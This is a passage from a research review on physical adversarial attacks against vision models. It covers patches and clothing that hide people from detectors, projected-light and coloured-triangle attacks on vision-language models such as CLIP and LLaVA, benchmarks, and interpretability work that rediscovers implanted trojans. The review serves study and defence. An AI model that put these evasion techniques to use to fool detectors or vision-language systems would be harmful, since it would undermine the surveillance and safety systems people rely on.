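How well the new pattern works against YOLOv9, released in 2024, depends heavily on the detector used to train it. The pattern trained on Faster R-CNN hid the person in more than half of cases, while the one trained on YOLOv8 did so in only 14%, even though YOLOv8 is more closely related to YOLOv9. When the researchers trained all the methods on YOLOv8, an older method called UV-Attack did better than theirs on five of the eight detectors they tested, which conflicts with their claim that the new method is consistently the best.

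When the person's size was not varied during optimisation, success on Faster R-CNN fell from 93.0% to 59.0%. Success rates also depend on how a miss is defined. With an older pattern called AdvTexture, Faster R-CNN missed the person 12% of the time when a box had to overlap the person by at least a tenth to count as a detection, and 62% of the time when it had to overlap by at least half. In many cases the detector had evidently found the person but drawn the box inaccurately, which would still reveal the person's presence.

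In the outdoor test, a drone filmed one person in a printed shirt and trousers while the pose, distance and viewpoint changed. Yan and colleagues report that the pattern worked on several detectors, including YOLOv8, but they did not test it on YOLOv9. Because the test used one wearer in one outfit, it gives little evidence of how well the pattern would work on other bodies or on fabrics that fold differently.

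### Attacks made of light

An attacker can also change the light that falls on an object without altering its surface. Researchers have done this with projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light. These patterns leave no trace on the object and can change from moment to moment.

Ambient light makes a painted pattern visible but reduces the contrast of a projected one. Direct sunlight delivers roughly 100,000 lux and the lamps in a bright office about 500. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over one square metre adds 3,000 lux, which is six times the office light but only 3% of the sunlight. The same projection may therefore dominate a scene indoors and be almost invisible outdoors. A projector also can only add light, and it reaches only the side of the object facing it.

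The *VIPA* renderer combines Gaussian splatting with a model of the projector's light. In the main experiment, the researchers photographed five scenes from 20 new viewpoints each and gave the pictures to three classifiers. The projection produced a wrong label in 74.9% of cases and the attacker's chosen label in 32.0%. Two earlier projector attacks, designed for a single viewpoint, produced a wrong label in 57% and 58% of cases and the chosen label in 19% and 7%.

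Surprisingly, making a separate projection for each classifier worked less well than using a single projection for all three. The separate projections produced a wrong label in 67.1% of cases and the chosen label in 21.8%. Optimising for several networks may discourage details that exploit one network's response to one view, but *VIPA* doesn't test this. Each scene needs its own photographs and about an hour of computing, so the method suits a fixed installation better than a passing car.

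*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a simpler pattern, a single triangle of coloured light. It targets vision-language models, which link images to text. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles that fix its corners. A genetic algorithm tests a set of triangles, combines and alters the most effective ones, and repeats. The attacker therefore needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

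On 300 photographs, the triangle cut the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, from 93–98% to 11–36%. The triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture. Zhao and colleagues also gave the altered pictures to models that answer questions. LLaVA-1.6's score, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 64 to 26. The researchers had optimised the triangles on the kind of image encoder they pair with LLaVA-1.6, so the attack was partly tailored to that model. The models date from early 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current ones would respond.

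These figures come from digital pictures, each with its own triangle. The program blended a half-transparent colour into the image, which only roughly imitates light. A real beam barely shows on a black surface, which reflects little light, and the projected shape bends over uneven objects. For the physical tests, the researchers shone coloured light onto objects and recorded videos of 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. The models misnamed objects in many frames, but the camera never moved, so the test provides no evidence that the attack works across viewpoints. The models' order of vulnerability also changed. OpenAI's CLIP had the lowest accuracy in the digital test but was among the models fooled less often in the physical one.

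### Benchmarks with controlled conditions

These teams chose their own cameras, lighting and detectors, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 23 physical attacks against 48 detectors in the CARLA simulator under identical conditions. For each attack in the main comparison, they generated 7,200 pictures covering ten kinds of weather, eight directions, two camera heights and five distances. They measured success as the relative fall in recall, which is the share of objects the detector finds. If recall drops from 90% to 45%, the success rate is 50%.

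ACTIVE exceeded 70% on some detectors, while other attacks on vehicles stayed below 20%. Most had trouble with the newest detectors in the test, including recent versions of YOLO. Attacks that hide people were weaker, mostly under 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because many are flat patches, whereas the stronger car patterns account for the car's whole shape. The most effective pattern for hiding people, AdvTexture, was also flat, but its design partly allowed for three-dimensional views.

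Success rates were often lower than in the original papers. Lian and colleagues say the likely reasons are stronger detectors and a wider range of conditions. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the vehicle patterns also came from research on depth estimation or aerial photographs and weren't designed for these detectors. The simulator may also misrepresent how well a pattern works in reality. In tests on YOLOv3 by Lou and colleagues, GCAC was more effective than ACTIVE in simulation but much less effective on the model car.

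Benchmarks that use real photographs, such as APRICOT and REAP, avoid a simulator's artificial scenes. But Yuan and Zhang point out that each photograph fixes one position, distance, light and background, so an evaluator can't move the camera to find where a patch stops working. They therefore reconstructed real places with Gaussian splatting, added a fixed patch to each reconstruction and rendered the scene from new positions.

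Yuan and Zhang checked the method against the photographs of seven objects with printed patches described earlier. The reconstructions predicted an overall success rate of 45.96%, and the real rate was 45.26%. A common shortcut, which bends a flat picture of the patch into perspective and pastes it onto the scene, predicted 51.72%. For close views beyond 45 degrees, the shortcut predicted 59.85% when the real rate was 0.19%. Tests that use this shortcut can therefore make a patch look view-robust when it isn't. The reconstructions also predicted too high a rate for nearly head-on views beyond 3 m, 42% against a real rate of 25%, so Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

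They then placed patches in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 street scenes, and changed one aspect of the view at a time. Targeted success was highest near the view they had optimised the patch for, and fell as the camera turned, moved around the object or backed away. Rotating the camera about its own line of sight reduced success less, because the patch keeps its size and shape. Larger patches were more effective, but also failed at steep angles and long distances.

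The choice of simulated views during optimisation explains much of this. Without EOT, targeted patches almost never worked away from the original view, and weak EOT helped only slightly. Strong EOT widened the range considerably, but making the simulated changes even larger brought no consistent gain. Most of the benefit came from simulating changes in geometry. Patches optimised only against blur, noise and compression were nearly useless from other positions, so a patch that survives a loss of detail can still fail if the attacker ignores how its shape changes with the view.

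In the street scenes, success also differed depending on which way the camera moved. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way turns the sign towards it and moving the camera the other way turns the sign away. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a detector that uses more of the surrounding scene, also failed in different parts of the range. A patch tested from one favourable position could therefore look equally dangerous to both detectors, even if it affects them at different points along the same road.

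## What view-robust patterns look like and why

In one sentence of their December 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues suggested that tiny perturbations fool a network by "numerical accumulation", which changes in the image easily disrupt, while obvious ones work through the network's pattern recognition, which is more robust. If they are right, a view-robust pattern contains something the network has learned to recognise, and studying the pattern might show what that is.

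### Accumulation and recognition

In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, 150,528 contributions of 0.00007 accumulated to about 10.5. If the camera moves and the signs of the perturbation and the weights no longer match except by chance, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically only about 0.03 (0.00007 times the square root of 150,528).

A deep network behaves like a linear model only over short distances. As Lu and colleagues explain, a common type of network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of cells and is linear within each. The gradient can differ from one cell to the next, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a large change to the image.

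The two mechanisms lead to different predictions. A perturbation that works by accumulation should look like noise and stop working after slight resampling, so that the network returns to the original label. A pattern that the network recognises should survive resampling, as pictures of real objects do, and should also work on other networks that have learned the same categories. When it fails to produce the target label, it should tend to produce a related one. If networks recognise objects roughly as people do, a person should be able to see some resemblance to the target in the pattern.

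Some results already described fit these predictions. Enlarging the perturbed picture of the tabby cat very slightly restored the right label. Halving the resolution undid the single-picture perturbations of stop signs but hardly affected the multi-view ones. However, Lu and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain this second result, so the result isn't an independent test of it.

The paper's evidence on transfer between networks is mixed. YOLO easily detected signs with small perturbations made for Faster R-CNN, but with large multi-view patterns it missed 57 of 104 digitally altered signs (55%) in front of trees and 18 of 156 (12%) against the sky. If YOLO had been responding to features of the patterns, the background should have mattered less. Poor contrast with the leaves may explain many of the misses, and the paper has no YOLO results for the unaltered signs in the same frames.

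A perturbation can be faint without being fragile, though the hypothesis also equates the two. Many of the flat images made by Athalye and colleagues with EOT looked identical to the originals but stayed adversarial under rotation and rescaling. Lu and colleagues had noticed that, in earlier pictures of a cat, a version that worked at many scales showed only slight blurring of the fur, while one that also withstood rotation had obvious artefacts. We therefore cannot identify the mechanism from a perturbation's visibility alone.

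### Near-miss labels

When the classifier did not label the printed turtle "rifle", it rarely gave the correct label either. The most common alternative was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". It often labeled the baseball, whose target was "espresso", as "coffee" or "bakery". Athalye and colleagues call this semantically relevant misclassification. Only a handful of the classifier's thousand labels relate to guns, so the turtle's results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

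The views of the turtle that failed to produce "rifle" still gave the network evidence for something like a gun. If the attack worked only by accumulation, the network might be expected to recognize the turtle again whenever the alignment broke down. The pattern must therefore affect features (properties of the input that the network represents and uses) that several related labels share.

This does not yet show that the turtle's shell contains a picture of a gun. A classifier computes the scores for "rifle" and "revolver" from the same final layer of features, and it probably gives similar weights to many of them. If so, anything that raises one score, whether a drawing of a barrel or meaningless noise, will tend to raise the other. Comparing these results with ordinary single-view perturbations aimed at the same labels would help. If "revolver" also came second for those, near-miss labels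 would reveal how the network organises its categories but would not distinguish the two mechanisms. Athalye and colleagues do not make this comparison. They also do not report how many near misses occurred among their 200 rendered objects, so the evidence comes from two printed objects.

### The toaster patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that an altered object should still look like the original. They used a variant of EOT to design a patch that makes a classifier give a chosen label to any scene containing it. The patch *p* maximises

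$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here *ŷ* is the chosen label, and *A* rotates and resizes the patch according to the transformation *t*, then pastes it onto the photograph *x* at location *l*. Averaging over photographs keeps the patch from depending on details of one background.

The classifier VGG16 labeled a real photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. Because the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, the patch can make "banana" less probable by raising the score for "toaster", without removing the evidence for the banana. If all other labels are negligible, "toaster" reaches 99% when its score is about 4.6 higher than that of "banana".

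Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effectiveness to how classifiers are trained. A training photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient object. They argue that the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. For each patch size, they pasted the patches and an ordinary picture of a toaster at random positions on 400 test images, and the toaster picture was much less effective. This result is consistent with the network recognising the patch as a toaster, since a patch could contain whatever the network uses to identify toasters in a more concentrated form than a real toaster does. However, we would also expect any successfully optimised patch to outperform the toaster picture, which was not optimised for the test.

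A viewer who knows the target can make out a distorted toaster in the published patch. Brown and colleagues don't claim this resemblance, and Wiyatno and colleagues write in their review that the patch "does not look like a real object". Neither paper reports asking people to name the patch without telling them the target. Brown and colleagues also made patches that had to stay close to a tie-dye peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness. Whatever the network responds to in the patch can evidently be present in a design that people see as something else.

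The turtle and the toaster patch are both designed to produce a particular label, so it makes sense to look for the target object in them. A pattern that hides a stop sign only has to lower the stop-sign score, so it has no target object to resemble. In one of Lu and colleagues' test videos, Faster R-CNN either missed the altered sign or labelled it a "kite". One of their tiny perturbations, made for a single picture, caused a sign to be labelled a "vase". Neither label helps much in explaining how the pattern works. The stop-sign patterns that inspired the hypothesis are therefore among the hardest cases for testing its most interesting prediction.

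### The same mathematics as feature visualisation

Researchers had been solving nearly the same optimisation problem to learn what the parts of a network respond to. In this method, called feature visualisation, they choose a part, such as a neuron, and search for an image that activates it strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and follow the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. Without other constraints, this produces an image full of high-frequency noise that the network responds to strongly. They consider this noise closely related to adversarial examples. They suspect that part of it comes from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

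One of the remedies is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. In the notation used for EOT, the search becomes

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[a(t(x))]$$

where *a* is the activation of the chosen part. If *a* is the logarithm of the probability of the attacker's label, and a penalty keeps the image close to an existing picture, this is the objective that Athalye and colleagues used for the turtle. The attacker averages over views so that the pattern will survive a moving camera, and the researcher does so to obtain a readable picture.

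Even small transformations were very effective. Olah and colleagues scaled the image by at most 5%, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, and shifted it by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more. Athalye and colleagues required their flat images to withstand over four times as much rotation and far larger changes of size. Yet many of their images showed no visible change, let alone a recognisable rifle or toaster, which suggests that averaging over views is not enough to make an image recognisable.

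Part of the explanation is that Olah and colleagues used different coordinates for the search as well as transformations. They described the image as a sum of waves, rescaled so that all the waves would have equal energy in natural images. Fine detail then builds up more slowly during the search. They could not tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. If it does steer the search, it acts as an image prior, a built-in preference for some images over others.

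They rank priors by strength. Without a prior, the search finds adversarial noise. With a very strong one, such as a generator trained on photographs, it finds realistic pictures, but it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. Transformations and penalties on fine detail lie in between. In an essay on feature visualisation, Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers have repeatedly adjusted the method to make its pictures easier to understand. Much of this effort went into removing high-frequency patterns that the networks do respond to, so a readable visualisation may leave out part of what activates the neuron.

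### From noise to pictures

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows how much a simple prior can achieve. It uses CLIP, a model that turns each image or phrase into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. A picture and its description should have similar embeddings, so the method starts with a phrase's embedding and searches for an image that matches it.

Changing the pixels directly produces an almost perfect match that looks like noise. So Fort and Whitaker don't adjust a single grid of pixels. They build the image from many grids of different sizes:

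$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each *P<sub>r</sub>* is an *r*×*r* grid of colours, with *r* running from 1 to 224. The 1×1 grid sets one colour for the whole image, the 2×2 grid sets one for each quarter, and the 224×224 grid can change individual pixels. The program enlarges all the grids to full size and adds them up. The tanh function then squeezes the sum into the range −1 to 1, so that the final values are valid pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1.

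At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each one at random by up to 56 pixels in either direction and adds random noise. Three versions of CLIP compare the copies with the phrase using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The program averages the gradients and adjusts all the grids at once. After 100 steps, which take seconds on one graphics processor, the results include recognisable volcanoes, streets in winter and national flags. CLIP was not trained to produce images, and the method involves no further training.

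Fort and Whitaker use three pictures to show what each ingredient contributes. Optimising the pixels directly gives an adversarial pattern. With the random shifts, the noise and the three models, some structure appears, but the picture is still incoherent. The result looks natural only when they also add the grids of different sizes. They report that the grids are not enough without the shifts and noise. Using three models improved the pictures only slightly, and some versions of CLIP worked very badly for no obvious reason. They show example pictures without scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how often each variant produces something recognisable.

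The incoherent middle picture matters most for adversarial patterns because the method behind it is the closest to an attacker's, with pixels optimised over random changes and several networks. It suggests that averaging over views moves a pattern part of the way from noise towards a picture, and that the prior accounts for much of the remaining change. The shifts and noise cover a far narrower range than the viewing conditions of a real object, since they include no changes of angle, scale or lighting. Fort and Whitaker did not print their images or test them from different positions, so nobody knows whether recognisable patterns of this kind are especially view-robust.

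### What the prior supplies

Fort and Whitaker point out that their images have the same frequency spectrum as natural photographs. In a photograph, the power at spatial frequency *f* falls roughly as 1/*f*², so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. A rough calculation suggests that the grids would produce much the same spectrum without the network, so the match may not show that CLIP has learned what natural images are like.

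Each cell of the grid *P<sub>r</sub>* covers about (224/*r*)² pixels and receives the sum of their gradients. A cell of the 8×8 grid covers 784 pixels, while a cell of the finest grid covers one, so broad areas of colour can change much faster than fine detail. A wave with *f* cycles across the image also fits only into grids with at least 2*f* cells on each side, for the same reason that a camera needs two pixels per cycle. One step therefore changes that wave in proportion to its strength in the gradient, multiplied by

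$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2 \approx 224^2\Big(\frac{1}{2f} - \frac{1}{224}\Big)$$

For all but the finest waves, the first term in the brackets dominates, so the change is roughly proportional to 1/*f* and its power to 1/*f*². If the gradient were random noise, equally strong at every frequency, a wave with 16 cycles would grow 22% as fast as one with 4 cycles and end up with about 5% of its power. An exact 1/*f*² spectrum would give 6%. The calculation ignores the tanh function and the details of resizing, and real gradients from CLIP are not random noise. Still, it shows that a natural spectrum is weak evidence about the network. Fort and Whitaker credit the spectrum to their use of many resolutions and acknowledge they have no complete theory of why this prevents adversarial solutions.

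A recognisable picture needs more than a natural spectrum, however. Waves with the right strengths but random positions add up to something like clouds. To make a volcano, the waves have to line up so that edges and areas of colour appear in the right places. Nobody has fitted the grids to photographs, so they contain no information about volcanoes. That information must come from CLIP, except for what the researchers add through their choice of prompts.

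In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues separate the two sources more cleanly by fixing the strength of each frequency in advance and optimising only how the waves line up. Because the spectrum is fixed, only the arrangement of the waves can reveal anything about the network. A useful control for Direct Ascent Synthesis would be to run it on a network with random weights. If the spectrum stayed the same and the volcano disappeared, that would show fairly directly which part each source supplies.

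The prompts matter because CLIP also responds to written words in images. Fort and Whitaker had to steer the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from spelling out the requested subject in the image. Both people and the network can recognise a written word, but it reveals little about how the network represents the object itself.

### Pictures from the layers of a language model

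*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, January 2026) also used Direct Ascent Synthesis, but to study individual layers of a network, and measured how recognisable the resulting images were. The team worked with Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They recorded one layer's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. The result is a direction that stands for the concept in that layer. They then searched for an image whose activations in the same layer pointed in that direction.

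The researchers did this for over a hundred concepts in seven layers, from layer 1 to layer 30. They asked a separate model, GPT-5, what each image showed, with or without a hint about the category ("What animal ...?"). The table gives the approximate share of layer 1 images that GPT-5 recognised.

| Category | Concepts | With a hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | over 50% | 45% |
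| Seasons | 4 | 70% | almost none |
| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 6 | 30% | almost none |
| Famous people | 10 | almost none | almost none |

The animals are the strongest evidence, because GPT-5 named almost half of them without a hint. Wybitul and colleagues argue that even with a hint, there are so many possible answers that chance hardly matters. That holds for animals, but there are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Layer 1 is the first layer of the language model, so the image reaches it only after passing through a complete vision encoder, a separate network that extracts visual features.

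In layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost zero for nearly every category. In a separate test with photographs, the directions for "apple" and "orange" in roughly the same layers were closer to the activations from white noise than to those from pictures of either fruit. This may explain the drop, because a search that favours natural-looking images would move away from better matches for the concept. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, did not have this problem, so the problem may be specific to Gemma.

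Many of the images that GPT-5 recognised would be hard for a person to identify, which suggests that a pattern can carry over between networks without showing something that people can see. Gemma and GPT-5 apparently respond to some of the same properties of these images, and those properties need not form a picture that a person could recognise.

### Robust patterns that look like texture

View-robust patterns vary widely in how recognisable they are. The clustered patches that hid people from YOLO v2 are patchworks of colour, and the camouflage for cars and clothing is mostly abstract. Patches made with an image generator look like real objects or scenes, but a generator trained on photographs would tend to produce natural pictures whatever the attacked network responded to.

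A robust pattern may show little of its target partly because of the objective the attacker optimises. Olah and colleagues found that images optimised for a class's probability looked worse than images optimised for its raw score. The usual explanation is that the search can raise a probability by making the other classes less likely, without adding much evidence for the class itself. Athalye and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both optimised the logarithm of a probability, so the turtle's pattern may work partly by erasing whatever identifies a turtle, which need not make it look like a gun. This remains a conjecture, because Olah and colleagues also suggest that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

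Texture also suits an attacker who needs a pattern to work from many views. Moving the camera closer may cut off part of an object, and moving it sideways shifts the object in the frame. A repeating pattern looks much the same wherever the frame cuts it, whereas a picture of a toaster loses its shape if half of it is missing. If the network uses texture as evidence for a class, averaging over many views may favour the texture over the whole object.

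Networks contain neurons of this kind. Olah and colleagues describe one whose visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that fur was the common element. Photographs from the training data broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. This mixture may reflect superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A pattern that activated either neuron from every angle would be working through recognition, as Lu and colleagues proposed, though a person might still see no dog or car in it.

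## Testing what a pattern says about the network

When a pattern makes a classifier output "dog" and a person sees fur in it, they may hypothesise that the network uses fur as evidence for dogs. This can be wrong even if the fur is plainly there, because the optimiser adjusted the whole pattern and the misclassification may come from fine detail that nobody notices. For example, the tie-dye peace sign of Brown and colleagues worked as an adversarial patch, although people see only a peace sign in it.

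A hypothesis about why a pattern works deserves some trust if it predicts errors not yet observed. If fur raises the classifier's score for "dog", an ordinary photograph of a fur hat should raise it too. The photograph was not optimised, so it has none of the hidden detail that might explain the original pattern's effect.

### Patches from an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built a method around this test. They first needed patterns that a person could describe, which pixel-optimised patches rarely are. So they used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, and changed the numbers in one of its internal layers. The later layers turn those numbers into a picture, so a change there alters shapes, colours and textures instead of single pixels. The search looks for the change δ that minimises

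$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(\delta, x, l, t)\big) + R\big(A(\delta, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

As with the toaster patch, *ŷ* is the target label, and *A* pastes a randomly transformed patch into a photograph *x*. The transformations include rotation, changes of perspective, blur, noise and colour shifts. But here the generator first draws the patch from the changed numbers. The added term *R* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine patterns.

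Casper and colleagues made some patches, which they call disguised, by adding terms that reward a picture for looking realistic and for resembling a class other than the target. Disguised patches are meant to help a person learn which unexpected things the network associates with the target, since a patch for "fly" that shows a fly would reveal very little.

### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

In the best-known example, the researchers tried to make a ResNet-50 classifier label pictures of bees "fly". A pixel-optimised patch showed fine patterns but no coherent object, whereas the patches from the generator contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the network classifies a bee together with colourful balls as a fly, so they looked for a real object with coloured circles on it. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network's label changed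 from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

Bees and flies are similar classes, so the picture of the bee probably already contained much of the evidence for "fly", and the traffic light's coloured circles only had to add enough to change the label. When Casper and colleagues designed patches to make the network label pictures of traffic lights as "fly", they got different features. They also applied feature visualisation to the label "fly" and found little that resembled a traffic light. The finding is therefore about the combination of a bee and a traffic light, and a researcher who looked only at what the network associates with flies would probably have missed it. The circles may matter because flies have large round eyes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

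This kind of test, which pastes one natural image into another to cause an unexpected label, is called a copy/paste attack. If it succeeds, the visible feature is enough to cause the error without optimised detail. The original patch may still have worked differently, since it could have combined the circles with something hidden. The test also does not completely isolate the circles, because a photograph of a traffic light contains a dark rectangle and perhaps some sky.

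The way Casper and colleagues chose their examples weakens the evidence further. They knew the target when they picked out the recurring motifs by eye. With one exception, they allowed themselves up to ten natural photographs for each attack, then showed the 6 pictures out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most. If an irrelevant photograph produced the target label by accident in 5% of pictures, it would have about a 4% chance of doing so in at least 6 of 50. With ten independent photographs of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so is about 32%. They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. It shows that some of these combinations fool the network, but it doesn't measure how often a person's reading of a patch is right.

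### The synthetic patch and the real object

To test whether the patches work when printed, Casper and colleagues generated 100 disguised ones and selected the ten that worked best digitally. They printed these and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network recognised every object correctly when there was no patch. With the patches, its average confidence in the target label was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318).

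A spread as large as the average means that the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. The 90 photographs are not independent, because they share ten patches and nine objects. If most of the variation comes from the patches, the standard error is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for 90 independent photographs. The average fell by less than half from screen to print, so the features survived the printer and camera reasonably well. However, the test does not vary distance and angle systematically, so it is much weaker evidence of view-robustness than the printed turtle. The printed patches were also disguised, unlike the ones that led to the traffic light.

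A photograph of the target makes a poor patch. When the researchers pasted random photographs of the target class into other pictures, the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024. If the network spread its confidence equally over its thousand labels, each would get 0.001. This test was digital and used unselected photographs, so dividing the printed patches' 0.312 by 0.0024 would give a misleading measure of how much better they work.

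Even so, the synthetic patches clearly worked better than photographs of the real object. Part of the reason is that each patch is the best result of a long search, while the photographs are random draws. The patch also covers only a sixteenth of the picture, and a photograph shrunk to that size has to compete with a much larger object. A synthetic patch doesn't have to look realistic, so its small area can hold whatever raises the target score most. Its success therefore shows which features the network weighs heavily, but not that the network mistakes the patch for the object in any sense a person would recognise.

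Shrinking a patch can also change which features affect the network's label. One patch aimed at the label "pufferfish" depicts a crane, and the network labelled it "crane" when it filled the frame. Casper and colleagues noticed that its colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish. They suggest that these may stand out more when the patch is small and the crane's finer details have faded. Someone who inspects a pattern at full size may therefore describe the wrong feature. The same problem arises with a moving camera, which records different details at each distance.

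### A baseball that makes a whale a shark

The prediction can also come from inside the network. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million images into GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells and averaged the activations in each cell. They then used feature visualisation to make a picture of each average. The resulting activation atlas gives an overview of the combinations of features that the network uses.

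To see what a cell contributes to a label, they took its activations *h* and the gradient of the label's score *s* with respect to them, and computed

$$h \cdot \nabla_h s$$

This estimates how much the activations raise the score, similar to how the earlier linear model multiplied each input by a weight. Carter and colleagues compared the estimates for two labels to see which cells contributed more to one than the other. One cell that contributed more to "great white shark" than to "grey whale" also contributed strongly to "baseball". They concluded that a single detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

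This predicts a strange error, which did occur. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and enlarging the baseball then changed it to "baseball". The same object can thus cause different errors at different sizes, which is another reason not to assume that a feature has the same effect at all distances.

The evidence is more systematic than for the traffic light. In tests on 1,000 training images, patches like the baseball produced the predicted label in about two out of five. The rate rose to about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with one made of random noise, to check that it was not simply covering up the whale. But they had chosen the examples of the "steam locomotive" detector that seemed to help identify a diver's air tank and the noodles that favoured "wok"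 over "frying pan", and the noodles worked less well. They studied only one network, and they acknowledge that many pairs of labels yield no such patch and that optimised patches are far more reliable.

### Automating the search

Both studies relied on a person to look at pictures and think of an object to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE. It works as follows:

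1. The program makes ten synthetic patches that turn one class into another, using the image generator.
2. It passes these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier and records the activations in the layer before the final one.
3. It selects the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. It excludes any image for which the target is already among the network's ten most likely labels.
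4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 pictures of the original class and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The third step replaces human judgement with a measure of similarity inside the network. The exclusion keeps the program from simply returning photographs of the target.

The program found working natural patches for all nine copy/paste attacks that earlier researchers had reported on ImageNet, and most had features similar to those in the earlier attacks. It also found new errors that are easy to describe. Adding a cat to an envelope made the network label it a carton, and adding young children to a tandem bicycle made it a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, in which cats may often sit in boxes. Other errors seem to come from the network's own representation, such as confusing red or orange cars with fiddler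 crabs, and parallel lines with spatulas.

The researchers paired each of the thousand classes with the five that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches that the program chose, 6.9% produced the target label in at least half of the pictures, after subtracting the rate without a patch. Among patches cut from photographs of the target and screened in the same proportion, 10.4% did. The earlier study reported only 0.0024, but it used unselected photographs and unrelated classes, while here the classes were similar and the program kept only the most effective patches. How well a real object works as a patch evidently depends a great deal on how the patches and classes are chosen.

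The method worked much less well when the two classes had little in common. The researchers tried to get the network to classify ten kinds of clothing as ten things found on roads, such as a fire engine or a traffic light. The synthetic patches usually succeeded in more than half of the pictures, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. The search may have missed suitable photographs, or the synthetic patches may work through something that no photograph contains in a strong enough form. In the second case, a description in terms of ordinary objects would be wrong. The turtle classified as a rifle and the baseball classified as an espresso also involve unrelated classes, so copy/paste tests help least with the view-robust patterns that most need explaining.

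### Rediscovering implanted flaws

Nobody knows all of a network's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how many a method misses. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by implanting weaknesses, called trojans. The feature that sets off a trojan is its trigger. For example, to make a fork trigger the label "cicada", they relabelled some training photographs that contained forks and trained the network further.

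The researchers implanted twelve trojans. Four were triggered by a small picture, such as a smiley face, four by a natural object, and four by a style, such as the texture of wood grain or elephant skin applied to the whole image. They then used nine tools to generate pictures of each trigger. For each tool, a different group of 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools, making 1,000 participants in total.

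With the best tools, which included SNAFUE and patches from an image generator, people averaged just under 50% correct answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Feature visualisation failed when it represented the image as a sum of waves, as Olah and colleagues had done, but a version that used a small network to draw the image was among the best tools. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the choice of prior can determine whether people see the right feature. Showing people the pictures from all the tools worked best, although the advantage was not statistically significant.

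In a separate test, Casper and colleagues tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a label. This task was easier because the images already contained the trigger, but most of the tools were at best slightly better at marking it than a simple edge detector.

No tool helped people identify the style triggers. This matters because many view-robust patterns may work through texture, as the clustered patches and the dog-fur neuron suggest. The tools may therefore be weakest on the type of feature that best survives a change of view. The problem could also lie with the participants, who may find it harder to recognise a style in a picture than an object such as a fork.

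Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited others to improve on these results and reported the outcome in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record in the tests with people. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers, using any method they chose. The table gives their guesses.

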